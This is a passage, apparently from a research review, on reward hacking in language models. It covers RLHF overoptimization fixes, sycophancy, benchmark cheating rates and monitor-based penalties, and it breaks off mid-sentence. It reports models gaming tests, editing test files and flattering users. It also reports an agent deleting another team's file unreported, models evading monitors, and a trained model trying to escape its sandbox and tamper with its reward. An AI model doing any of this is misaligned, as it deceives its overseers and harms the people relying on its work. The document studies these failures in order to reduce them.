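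These numbers rest on assumptions that the post calls unrealistic, and nobody has measured the quantities in a real training run. The calculation also leaves out chance, which matters when a behavior is rare. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzles in which the right action was rare. Each run learned the action everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether a run learned it was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action would win, and with about 35 such groups the chance was even. The threshold depended on the training settings, so it wouldn't carry over directly to a large model. But the result suggests that two runs with the same recipe could differ in whether they learn a rare habit.

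In the toy model, adding environments also adds training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures behind a change in a trait. The framework predicts that even with compute fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This is plausible because spreading the same training over more environments leaves less of it to reinforce a trick that works in only one. If developers spread 10,000 updates evenly over 1,000 environments, each local trick can benefit from only ten, while a general strategy can still benefit from all 10,000.

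This would create a problem for the engineering view. Varied training is a standard remedy for narrow tricks, such as a lookup table of six test dates, because they are useless in other environments. Thinking about the grader works in almost every environment, so varied training would be less effective against it.

However, trying to do what the user asked also works almost everywhere, as reward-seeking does. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that the same is true of arithmetic. The toy model compares reward-seeking only with local habits, so it can't show that reward-seeking would beat a general habit of helpfulness. When the instructions are complete and the verifier is right, both can earn full marks, and variety alone favors neither.

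Other factors would then have to break the tie. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that involves no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. The same argument applies to several related motives centered on doing well in training, so it doesn't single out reward-seeking. By contrast, Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* emphasizes what a model brings to reinforcement learning from its earlier training. A model that starts out mostly trying to help might stay that way, just as correct responses won on the easier task in the softmax example.

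Some forms of reward-seeking might also do little harm. *Physics of RL* notes that a model could work out what a *good* grader would reward, and then behave well in situations it had never seen. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* sees more cause for concern, but describes the misbehavior of current models as still somewhat incoherent. These models hardcode test cases and downplay problems to score well, but they don't consistently pursue a high score in everything they do.

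### Flawed verifiers, outcome rewards or any strong training

Højmark and colleagues also measured the effect of training on a flawed verifier. Redwood Research had trained two open models with RLVR on coding tasks, and both learned to pass by editing the test files. The average grader gap of gpt-oss-120b on the choice between list comprehensions and for-loops rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after. Kimi K2.5's gap rose less, from 2 to 15, which matches Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the hacking less deeply.

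The documents about coding style never mentioned the test files, so gpt-oss-120b appears to have learned something broader than one trick. That would be another reason to fix verifiers, since a loophole may teach a model to pursue the grader more generally, in addition to teaching it the hack. But the experiment compared the hacking models with only the original models, so it can't show how much of the increase came from hacking and how much from reinforcement learning itself. Separating the two would require a third model trained for just as long on tests it couldn't edit.

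The o3 run comes closer to testing the disposition claim, because OpenAI saw very little successful reward hacking in its training environments over the same period. Reward-seeking seems to have grown anyway. This is the best evidence so far that removing visible hacks isn't enough, but it isn't a test with a flawless verifier, because OpenAI could count only the hacks it noticed and some tasks may have had incomplete instructions. Højmark and colleagues themselves suggest that developers could treat a sudden rise in the grader gap as a sign that a grader is rewarding something they didn't intend.

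The evidence also doesn't show that outcome-based training is the main cause of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues suspect it is, but they didn't compare it with training that also judged the model's reasoning. Their argument that tracking the grader increases reward under almost any reward function applies equally to a reward model in RLHF. They expect that a chat model trained that way might think about rewards mostly in conversation, as a coding model does when it writes code. Reinforcement learning isn't necessary either, since the version of gpt-oss-120b that they trained to please the grader learned to do so by imitating examples.

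Outcome rewards could still make the problem worse, because they never penalize a successful attempt for reasoning about the grader. One reader of *Physics of RL* guesses that reward-seeking arises when the reward depends only on the result, and proposes rewarding models for staying on task. This would add a judge of the model's reasoning, giving the model another grader to think about. OpenAI warns that training against visible signs of metagaming may only teach a model to hide them.

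## Did engineering fixes for reward gaming work in the RLHF era?

Before verifiable rewards, developers spent several years training language models against learned reward models. The language models learned to write needlessly long answers and to agree with users who were wrong. Researchers tried many fixes and reported how much of the gaming remained. Their results are useful for judging the structural and engineering views because they show how far repeated engineering got against a stubborn problem. However, most of the experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how today's models behave.

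### How overoptimization grows

Overoptimization is training past the point where a rising proxy reward still improves the true objective. Measuring it requires scoring the policy on the true objective throughout training, and having people do this would have cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

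The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gold score, which starts at zero. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, so it measures how far training has moved the policy. With a larger α, the gold score rises more as the policy moves, and with a larger β, the proxy's errors start to lower the gold score sooner.

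If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. It returns to zero when d is about 7.4. The policy is then no better than before training, although its proxy score may still be rising. The formula also implies that at twice the best distance, the policy still keeps 61 percent of its peak gain, whatever the values of α and β.

Larger reward models left α almost unchanged but reduced β. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak to a distance of 4.5 and raises it to 1.79. A larger reward model therefore allows more useful training before the decline, but doesn't prevent it. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

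Gao and colleagues found some evidence against the claim that more capable policies hack a fixed reward more. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from training because it started out better, but both reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same distance from the initial policy, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. However, two sizes are too few to show a clear trend. The researchers also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formula for predicting gold scores might fail for models that could.

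The pattern also appeared in later methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

### Staying close to the starting model

The standard defense was a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not change the score at a given distance from the starting model. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

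Strong enough penalties prevented overoptimization, but they also reduced performance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization with a single reward model, and this noticeably lowered the final gold score.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found the same trade-off in answers to web questions. Standard training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. Tripling the KL penalty brought the average down to 120, but AI judges preferred these answers to the standard model's only 45 percent of the time. The untrained model's answers beat the standard model's 42 percent of the time, so the stronger penalty removed more than half of the improvement along with most of the extra length.

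A KL penalty alone can't guarantee fewer hacks, and early stopping also requires developers to know when to stop, which takes occasional checks by people or a better reward model. Early stopping was still practical in RLHF, where a fairly short run could make a model much more helpful. DeepSeek's brief use of preference-based rewards at the end of R1's training was a late example.

### Combining several reward models

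If one reward model overrates a bad response by accident, others may not overrate it too. An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining them: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

Suppose five reward models give a misleading response scores of 2.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and all give an honest response 0.5.

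| Rule | Misleading response | Honest response |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.35 | 0.50 |

A single faulty reward model is enough to make the average favor the misleading response. Both cautious rules favor the honest one.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had, and in some experiments mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. They first tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Even with 12,500 responses per prompt, no overoptimization occurred under the cautious rules. Ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 percent with clean labels and by 70 to 75 percent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules had to be combined with a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01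 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model had needed. The penalty reduced performance almost not at all.

Results were less encouraging with real human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google built ensembles of five reward models. In some ensembles, all five models shared one pretraining run, the initial training on a large body of text. In others, each model came from a separate run. For Reddit post summaries, the researchers used best-of-n sampling and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting model.

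| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90% |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. A language model not trained on those comparisons detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for hacks that even the more diverse ensembles had missed, and found five. About 8 percent of the assistant responses in the preference data contained lists, but after training around 50 percent of responses did. Summaries doubled in length and copied more text from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because leaving numbers out avoids getting them wrong.

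The ensembles failed on these hacks because all their members made the same mistake. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining any number of reward models with a shared bias leads the policy toward their biased average. This probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. The labels that Coste and colleagues flipped at random gave the reward models no consistent pattern to learn, but human raters' slight preference for longer summaries gave them one. The same distinction applies to random and systematic errors in a verifier.

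### Removing the reward for length

Writing longer responses was the most familiar exploit of the period. Singhal and colleagues trained models on three sets of preferences: answers to web questions from WebGPT, technical answers from Stack Exchange, and synthetic conversations called RLCD. When they compared only responses of similar length, 2 percent of the reward gained in training remained for WebGPT, 27 percent for RLCD, and 53 percent for Stack Exchange.

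The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, this worked nearly as well as the learned reward. AI judges preferred the length-trained model to the starting model 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the model trained on the learned reward. The judges' preference for long answers doesn't fully explain this. The length-trained answers were only 18 tokens longer than the originals, while picking the longest of eight ordinary answers added 41 tokens and won 48 percent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers and so pushed it toward more descriptive ones.

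Raters in the WebGPT comparisons had a mild bias toward longer answers, choosing them 55.7 percent of the time. Yet among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward model relied heavily on length because it is easier to detect than most other signs of quality. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they survive when a complicated preference becomes a single number.

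Singhal and colleagues tried four fixes during reinforcement learning: a stronger KL penalty, a direct penalty on length, rescaled rewards, and discarding overlong outputs. In some runs the model failed to learn at all, and in all the others its answers were still longer than the starting model's.

Changing the preference data worked better, but only on one of three datasets. The researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange, the trained model's answers became shorter than the starting model's (148 tokens, down from 203), and judges preferred them to the standard model's 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, the rebalanced reward model agreed with raters only 52.6 percent of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed.

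*ODIN* (2024), from researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, splits the reward into two scores whose sum must predict the raters' choices. Training pushes one score to correlate with response length and the other not to. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the other. This reduced the reward's correlation with length to −0.03, and agreement with raters fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. In a small study, human raters preferred the resulting models' responses to responses of similar length from models trained on an ordinary reward.

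The corrected reward was still biased toward longer answers. It agreed with raters 82.4 percent of the time when they had preferred the longer of two answers, but only 45.4 percent of the time, below chance, when they had preferred the shorter one. The ordinary reward model's figures were 86.8 and 39.3 percent, so the fix narrowed the gap by less than a quarter. The corrected score may still respond to things that tend to accompany length, such as extra detail.

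ODIN also requires developers to know about a bias and be able to measure it. The 2024 study of direct alignment methods found that correcting for length didn't reduce overoptimization and might have made it worse. The policies may have started exploiting other flaws instead, but the study's win rates alone can't establish that.

### Fresh preference data

To keep a reward model reliable as the policy changes, developers can collect new comparisons from the current policy, retrain the reward model, and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would predict if they divided the total distance equally among k rounds:

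R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

In the earlier example, the gold score of a policy trained in a single round falls back to zero at a distance of 7.4. With four rounds, the score at that distance would be about 5.1. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the rounds became short enough.

Anthropic tried the approach with human raters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic collected comparisons from several versions of the model at once, because a single trained policy tends to produce responses that are too alike. Response quality improved, but the new model also had about 20 percent more data and better training settings, so fresh data may not explain all of the improvement.

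*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds more carefully, using a gold model. Overoptimization shrank from one round to the next, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable method, but it limited how much the policy could gain. The paper concludes that completely eliminating overoptimization "remains unattainable". More data per round might help, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier work seldom examined how far a policy can move with a given amount of preference data.

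### Sycophancy

The fixes so far are all meant for cases where people's judgments are right and the reward model copies them imperfectly. Sycophancy, or seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, is harder to fix because the raters themselves sometimes reward it. Gold-model experiments can't capture this problem because they use the gold model's judgment as the ground truth.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer and asked if it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27 percent.

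The researchers then analyzed 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose a response if it matched the user's views or was truthful. No single feature changed this probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so the bias toward the user's views was also mild.

The preference for sycophantic responses was strong enough to affect the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Sharma and colleagues tested the model on responses to 266 common misconceptions. A persuasive response that agreed with the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowd workers, who couldn't look anything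 up, also made more mistakes on the harder misconceptions, so more ratings of the same kind would probably not have solved the problem.

Optimizing this reward had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated more of users' mistakes. But best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, including the repetition of mistakes. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward wasn't its only cause, but optimizing it didn't remove the behavior.

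In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because the update had made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

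The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the test results and user feedback. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted an earlier statement in which OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

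The sycophancy problem had a specific cause and a quick repair, which gives some support to the engineering view. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behavior problems block a release. But the company had caused the problem by trying to improve its reward, and its trial with users was poorly suited to catching it, because a model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test of approval. Restoring the old version also did not settle how to use users' ratings safely.

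Sycophancy was still common in open models in 2026. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 training checkpoints from five model families. Abandoning a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent from models trained only to predict text, but it appeared in every model with further training. When the user proposed a specific alternative, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training included both imitation of example answers and preference training, so these results don't show that the reward alone was responsible.

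It is hard to say whether sycophancy has become less common since 2023. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways researchers measure it, so a fall in one measure might not show up in another. They also found that none of the research tested whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

### Convergence, substitution or containment?

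Most of these experiments used different models and measures, which makes the fixes hard to compare. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them under the same conditions. With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training against a learned reward model raised the sycophancy rate from 34.1 to 67.6 percent. Average length in a summarization task rose from 142 to 341 tokens, and the share of coding answers that gamed visible tests rose from 3.8 to 56.9 percent. The table shows how much of each increase the fixes removed.

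| Fix | Sycophancy | Length | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 41% | 40% | 25% |
| Ensemble | 53% | 61% | 31% |
| ODIN | 57% | 75% | 35% |
| Retraining the reward model on known hacks | 73% | 79% | 46% |
| Beigi and colleagues' detector | 93% | 92% | 73% |

To build their detector, Beigi and colleagues trained one model to exploit the reward model and a second network to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. They then reduced the reward for suspicious responses. Helpfulness fell only from 79.2 to 78.6 with the detector, whereas the older fixes lowered it to 70.1 (KL penalty) and 66.9 (ensemble). These results are promising, but the researchers were testing their own method, and they checked the detector's examples of good responses against correct answers. The detector therefore had information that the reward model lacked, much like the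 audits that Moya and colleagues used.

The record as a whole looks like this:

| Fix | Target | Measured gain | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Errors on unfamiliar responses | A later and higher peak in the gold score | The decline after the peak |
| KL penalty or early stopping | Distance from the starting model | No overoptimization at a penalty weight of 0.2 | A clear loss of performance |
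| Ensemble | Errors that differ between reward models | Up to 75% higher gold score | Shared biases, such as lists in half of responses |
| Balanced preference data | Length bias | Shorter and better answers on Stack Exchange | Little or no benefit on two other datasets |
| ODIN | Length bias | Correlation with length cut to −0.03 | 45.4% agreement when raters preferred the shorter answer |
| Fresh preference data | Outdated reward models | Less overoptimization in each round | A plateau after about three rounds |
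| Withdrawal of the GPT-4o update | Sycophancy | Previous version restored within days | Sycophancy in every further-trained open model tested in 2026 |

The fixes do not seem to have been converging on a solution, since none kept shrinking the problem with each round of work. Repeated rounds of fresh data came closest, but the improvement leveled off. Some evidence suggests that models replaced one exploit with another. For example, Beigi and colleagues found that a model trained to game code tests also became more sycophantic, although nothing rewarded it for that. But few experiments fixed one exploit and then searched for new ones, so nobody knows how often this happened.

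The fixes of the RLHF era are best described as containing reward gaming rather than eliminating it. Developers kept these exploits at a level that most users would tolerate, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when the bad update came out. Containment took continuing effort and sacrificed some performance, and one poorly balanced reward could undo it. This is evidence against the strongest structural claim, that no practical fix can keep reward hacking under control, but it gives little reason to expect that developers would eventually eliminate the problem.

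Verifiable rewards were in a sense the most radical fix, because they removed the learned judge and its bias toward long or flattering answers. But special-casing tests then became a major problem, so the change from RLHF to RLVR shows one form of reward gaming replacing another more clearly than anything within the RLHF period.

The older fixes carry over unevenly to reasoning models. KL penalties and early stopping are less attractive because these models have to move far from their starting point. Several verifiers should help only if they miss different exploits, which is unlikely if they all run the same incomplete tests. Correcting for a known bias is harder when the exploit is a program that recognizes its tests than when it is a long answer. The overoptimization formula may not apply, because it describes how a learned score gradually fails, while a verifier may have a single loophole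 that the policy either finds or doesn't.

Repairing the verifier whenever someone finds a hack is similar to collecting fresh preference data in RLHF, but it may work better. More tests can reveal that a program meant to read dates only looks up stored answers, whereas more ratings from the same people wouldn't have corrected their preference for answers that agreed with them.

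## How far have developers reduced reward hacking in reasoning models?

Developers can evidently reduce reward hacking a great deal, but even the best models in the newest tests cheat sometimes. On an independent test published in December 2026, the best reasoning model cheated in about 1 percent of runs and the worst in 63 percent.

These tests use fully trained models, so a model's cheating rate on them doesn't measure how often it cheated during training.

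### METR's tests of o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2025, the research organization METR, which tests AI models, reported a surge in cheating. Its report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, counted a run as reward hacking if the model exploited a bug in the scoring code or subverted the task's setup instead of solving the task. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned it.

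The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the tasks. On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it hacked in about 30 percent of runs, more than 43 times as often, and on one task it hacked every time. METR suggests this was partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

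Most of this behavior isn't explained by models misunderstanding what users want. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacking plans matched the user's intention, and it said no every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them. Among the people who had attempted its tasks, METR knew of only one comparable case of cheating, even though they were paid more for higher scores.

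METR's count was probably too low, since its two ways of finding hacks each missed some that the other caught. Some cases were also hard to classify. In one programming task, o3 often tried to read a nonexistent list of answers. METR counted this as hacking because the model might have learned to do this in training.

A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same supporting software. This time, cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibited. METR didn't publish the rate, but it showed how much the cheating distorted its main measurement, the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it from more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer,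 *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

| How METR treated runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable. Excluding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the longer tasks, so the model must have cheated in every run of those tasks. This fits the earlier evidence that models hack more when tasks are hard to complete honestly.

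GPT-5.6 Sol was newer and more capable than most of the models it was compared with, so the result is consistent with the claim that hacking grows with scale. But it is only one model, and OpenAI changed much more than the amount of training. METR also notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

### What developers report themselves

Developers publish their own findings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 as evidence that recent leading models still reward hack.

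The cards are most useful for showing what kinds of hack occur. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes several that Anthropic hadn't seen in earlier models. In one, the model kept repeating a speed measurement to try to get a good result, and described this in its notes as "same code, lucky measurement". Anthropic used AI tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training.

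A new kind of hack doesn't mean that hacking has become more common. A lower reported rate of hacking in a new system card shows progress only if the developer kept the same tasks, prompts and definition of hacking, and outsiders can seldom check whether it did.

### The UK's cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which compared five models on capture-the-flag tasks. In these tasks, a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Since the tasks call for hacking, AISI counted an action as cheating only if it fell outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. Examples include searching the internet for the solution, attacking a computer that wasn't the target, and probing the testing software for the answer.

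The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, based on 475 runs per model.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 2 to 3 percentage points, so the difference between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the order of the three models in between could be due to chance. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the language model it used to find cheating may have missed some cases.

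AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. It concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a good deal in addition to capability. This is evidence against a simple version of the scaling claim, although a sample of five models from two companies is too small to rule out a modest trend. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest cheating rate METR had detected with its own setup, did not stand out in AISI's tests.

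Asking the models about their cheating didn't work well as a check. They said the cheating was wrong less than half the time, and sometimes described a forbidden action as allowed. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect real misunderstanding, so the cheating rates it reports may include honest mistakes about the rules as well as deliberate shortcuts.

The most extreme case came from a task that was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. One model tried to reach AISI's testing systems by running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. Beren Millidge blamed the Hugging Face break-in on an impossible task too, and developers can check for tasks with this flaw.

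A narrower definition of cheating gives much smaller numbers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation checked runs on 40 computer-hacking tasks for cases where a model had solved the task by finding the answer online. It identified three for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it tested. The count excluded failed attempts and all other ways of cheating.

### Gray Swan's comparison of 20 models

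The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives AI agents ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

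| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6 and 44.1 percent. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic.

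The small differences near the top mean little because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Opus 5 is well outside that range at 14.1 percent, so Anthropic seems to have made real progress between the two versions, at least on these scenarios. The gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Google's Gemini 4 models is even larger, though it may partly reflect differences in the models' size and purpose.

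### Why the rates don't form a trend

These figures shouldn't be joined into one curve, because the apparent trend depends on which o3 result comes first. If the curve ran from o3's 30 percent on RE-Bench in 2025 through GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6 percent at AISI to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent at Gray Swan, OpenAI would appear to have almost solved the problem in a year and a half. Hacking would instead seem to have risen sharply and then returned to roughly where it began if the curve started with o3's 0.7 percent on HCAST.

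Even a single model can cheat at very different rates in different tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports quick experiments with "honeypots", tasks that offer a tempting chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in roughly 10 percent of runs overall and in 34 percent on one of the tasks. Gray Swan's figure for the same model is 4.1 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 in peralice's tests, while Gray Swan found the two models level.

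Comparisons are most informative between models that took the same test at about the same time. They can show that one developer's model cheats less than another's, but explaining why requires evidence about how the models were trained.

### Repairing the training environments

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes in unusual detail an attempt to repair these environments.

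In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after it saw signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments before resuming training.

By spring, the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as reward hacks, broken tasks and configuration errors, and put them back only after fixing them.

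This partly tests 1a3orn's guess that a handful of people could probably find the cause of such misbehavior in a month or two. A month's work uncovered a great many flaws, but some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

To study the effects of hackable environments, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real ones that it knew to be hackable. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. The original model and several of Anthropic's released models behaved less badly in the same simulations.

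The experiment is good evidence that hackable environments can cause serious misbehavior and that repairing them is worthwhile. It doesn't measure how much hacking the spring repairs removed. Measuring that would require training the same model on the environments from before and after the freeze. Anthropic describes its repairs as a major reason its released models behave better, but doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

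The cost was noticeable but affordable for a large company, though it is less clear whether it will stay that way. In a later assessment of its security incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. It also admitted that its tests before release had not revealed how severe the misalignment was.

### Penalizing the hacks that a monitor detects

Developers may be able to recognize when a model cheats even if they haven't found and closed the loophole it uses. The simplest approach is to have a monitor check each attempt and to subtract reward when it detects a hack. The monitor can be another language model or a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model being trained.

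Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They built three environments in which it learned to hack without any encouragement from prompts or earlier examples:

- In a coding environment, it could overwrite the tests.
- In a medical chat, it could agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis.
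- In a biography task, it could invent facts to make the text more detailed.

They repeated every experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. A run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers at some point in training, or if correct answers became much rarer than before training.

In the coding environment, most runs with an ordinary penalty still ended in hacking. Wong and colleagues found that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it, as did Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*.

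A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time, with random errors. These did at least as well as realistic monitors with the same or higher initial accuracy. With the 90 percent monitor, hacks received a lower average reward than honest attempts, 0.8 points compared with about 1.25. Random errors also did less harm than systematic ones in the earlier experiments with flawed verifiers.

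The researchers used these lessons to design better monitors for the medical and biography environments, and some of these monitors brought hacking back down to its level before training. This suggests that carefully designed penalties can work, but the experiments used one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers.

METR proposed that when the monitor detects a hack, developers repair the scoring function instead of penalizing the model. This is safer, but each repair takes work.

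### Learning from hacks in parameters that can be deleted

Ward and colleagues found another use for a monitor, in work that Anthropic published on its research blog in October 2026. Most of the researchers came from MATS, a training program in AI safety, and one from Anthropic. Their method, GRAFT, never changes the reward:

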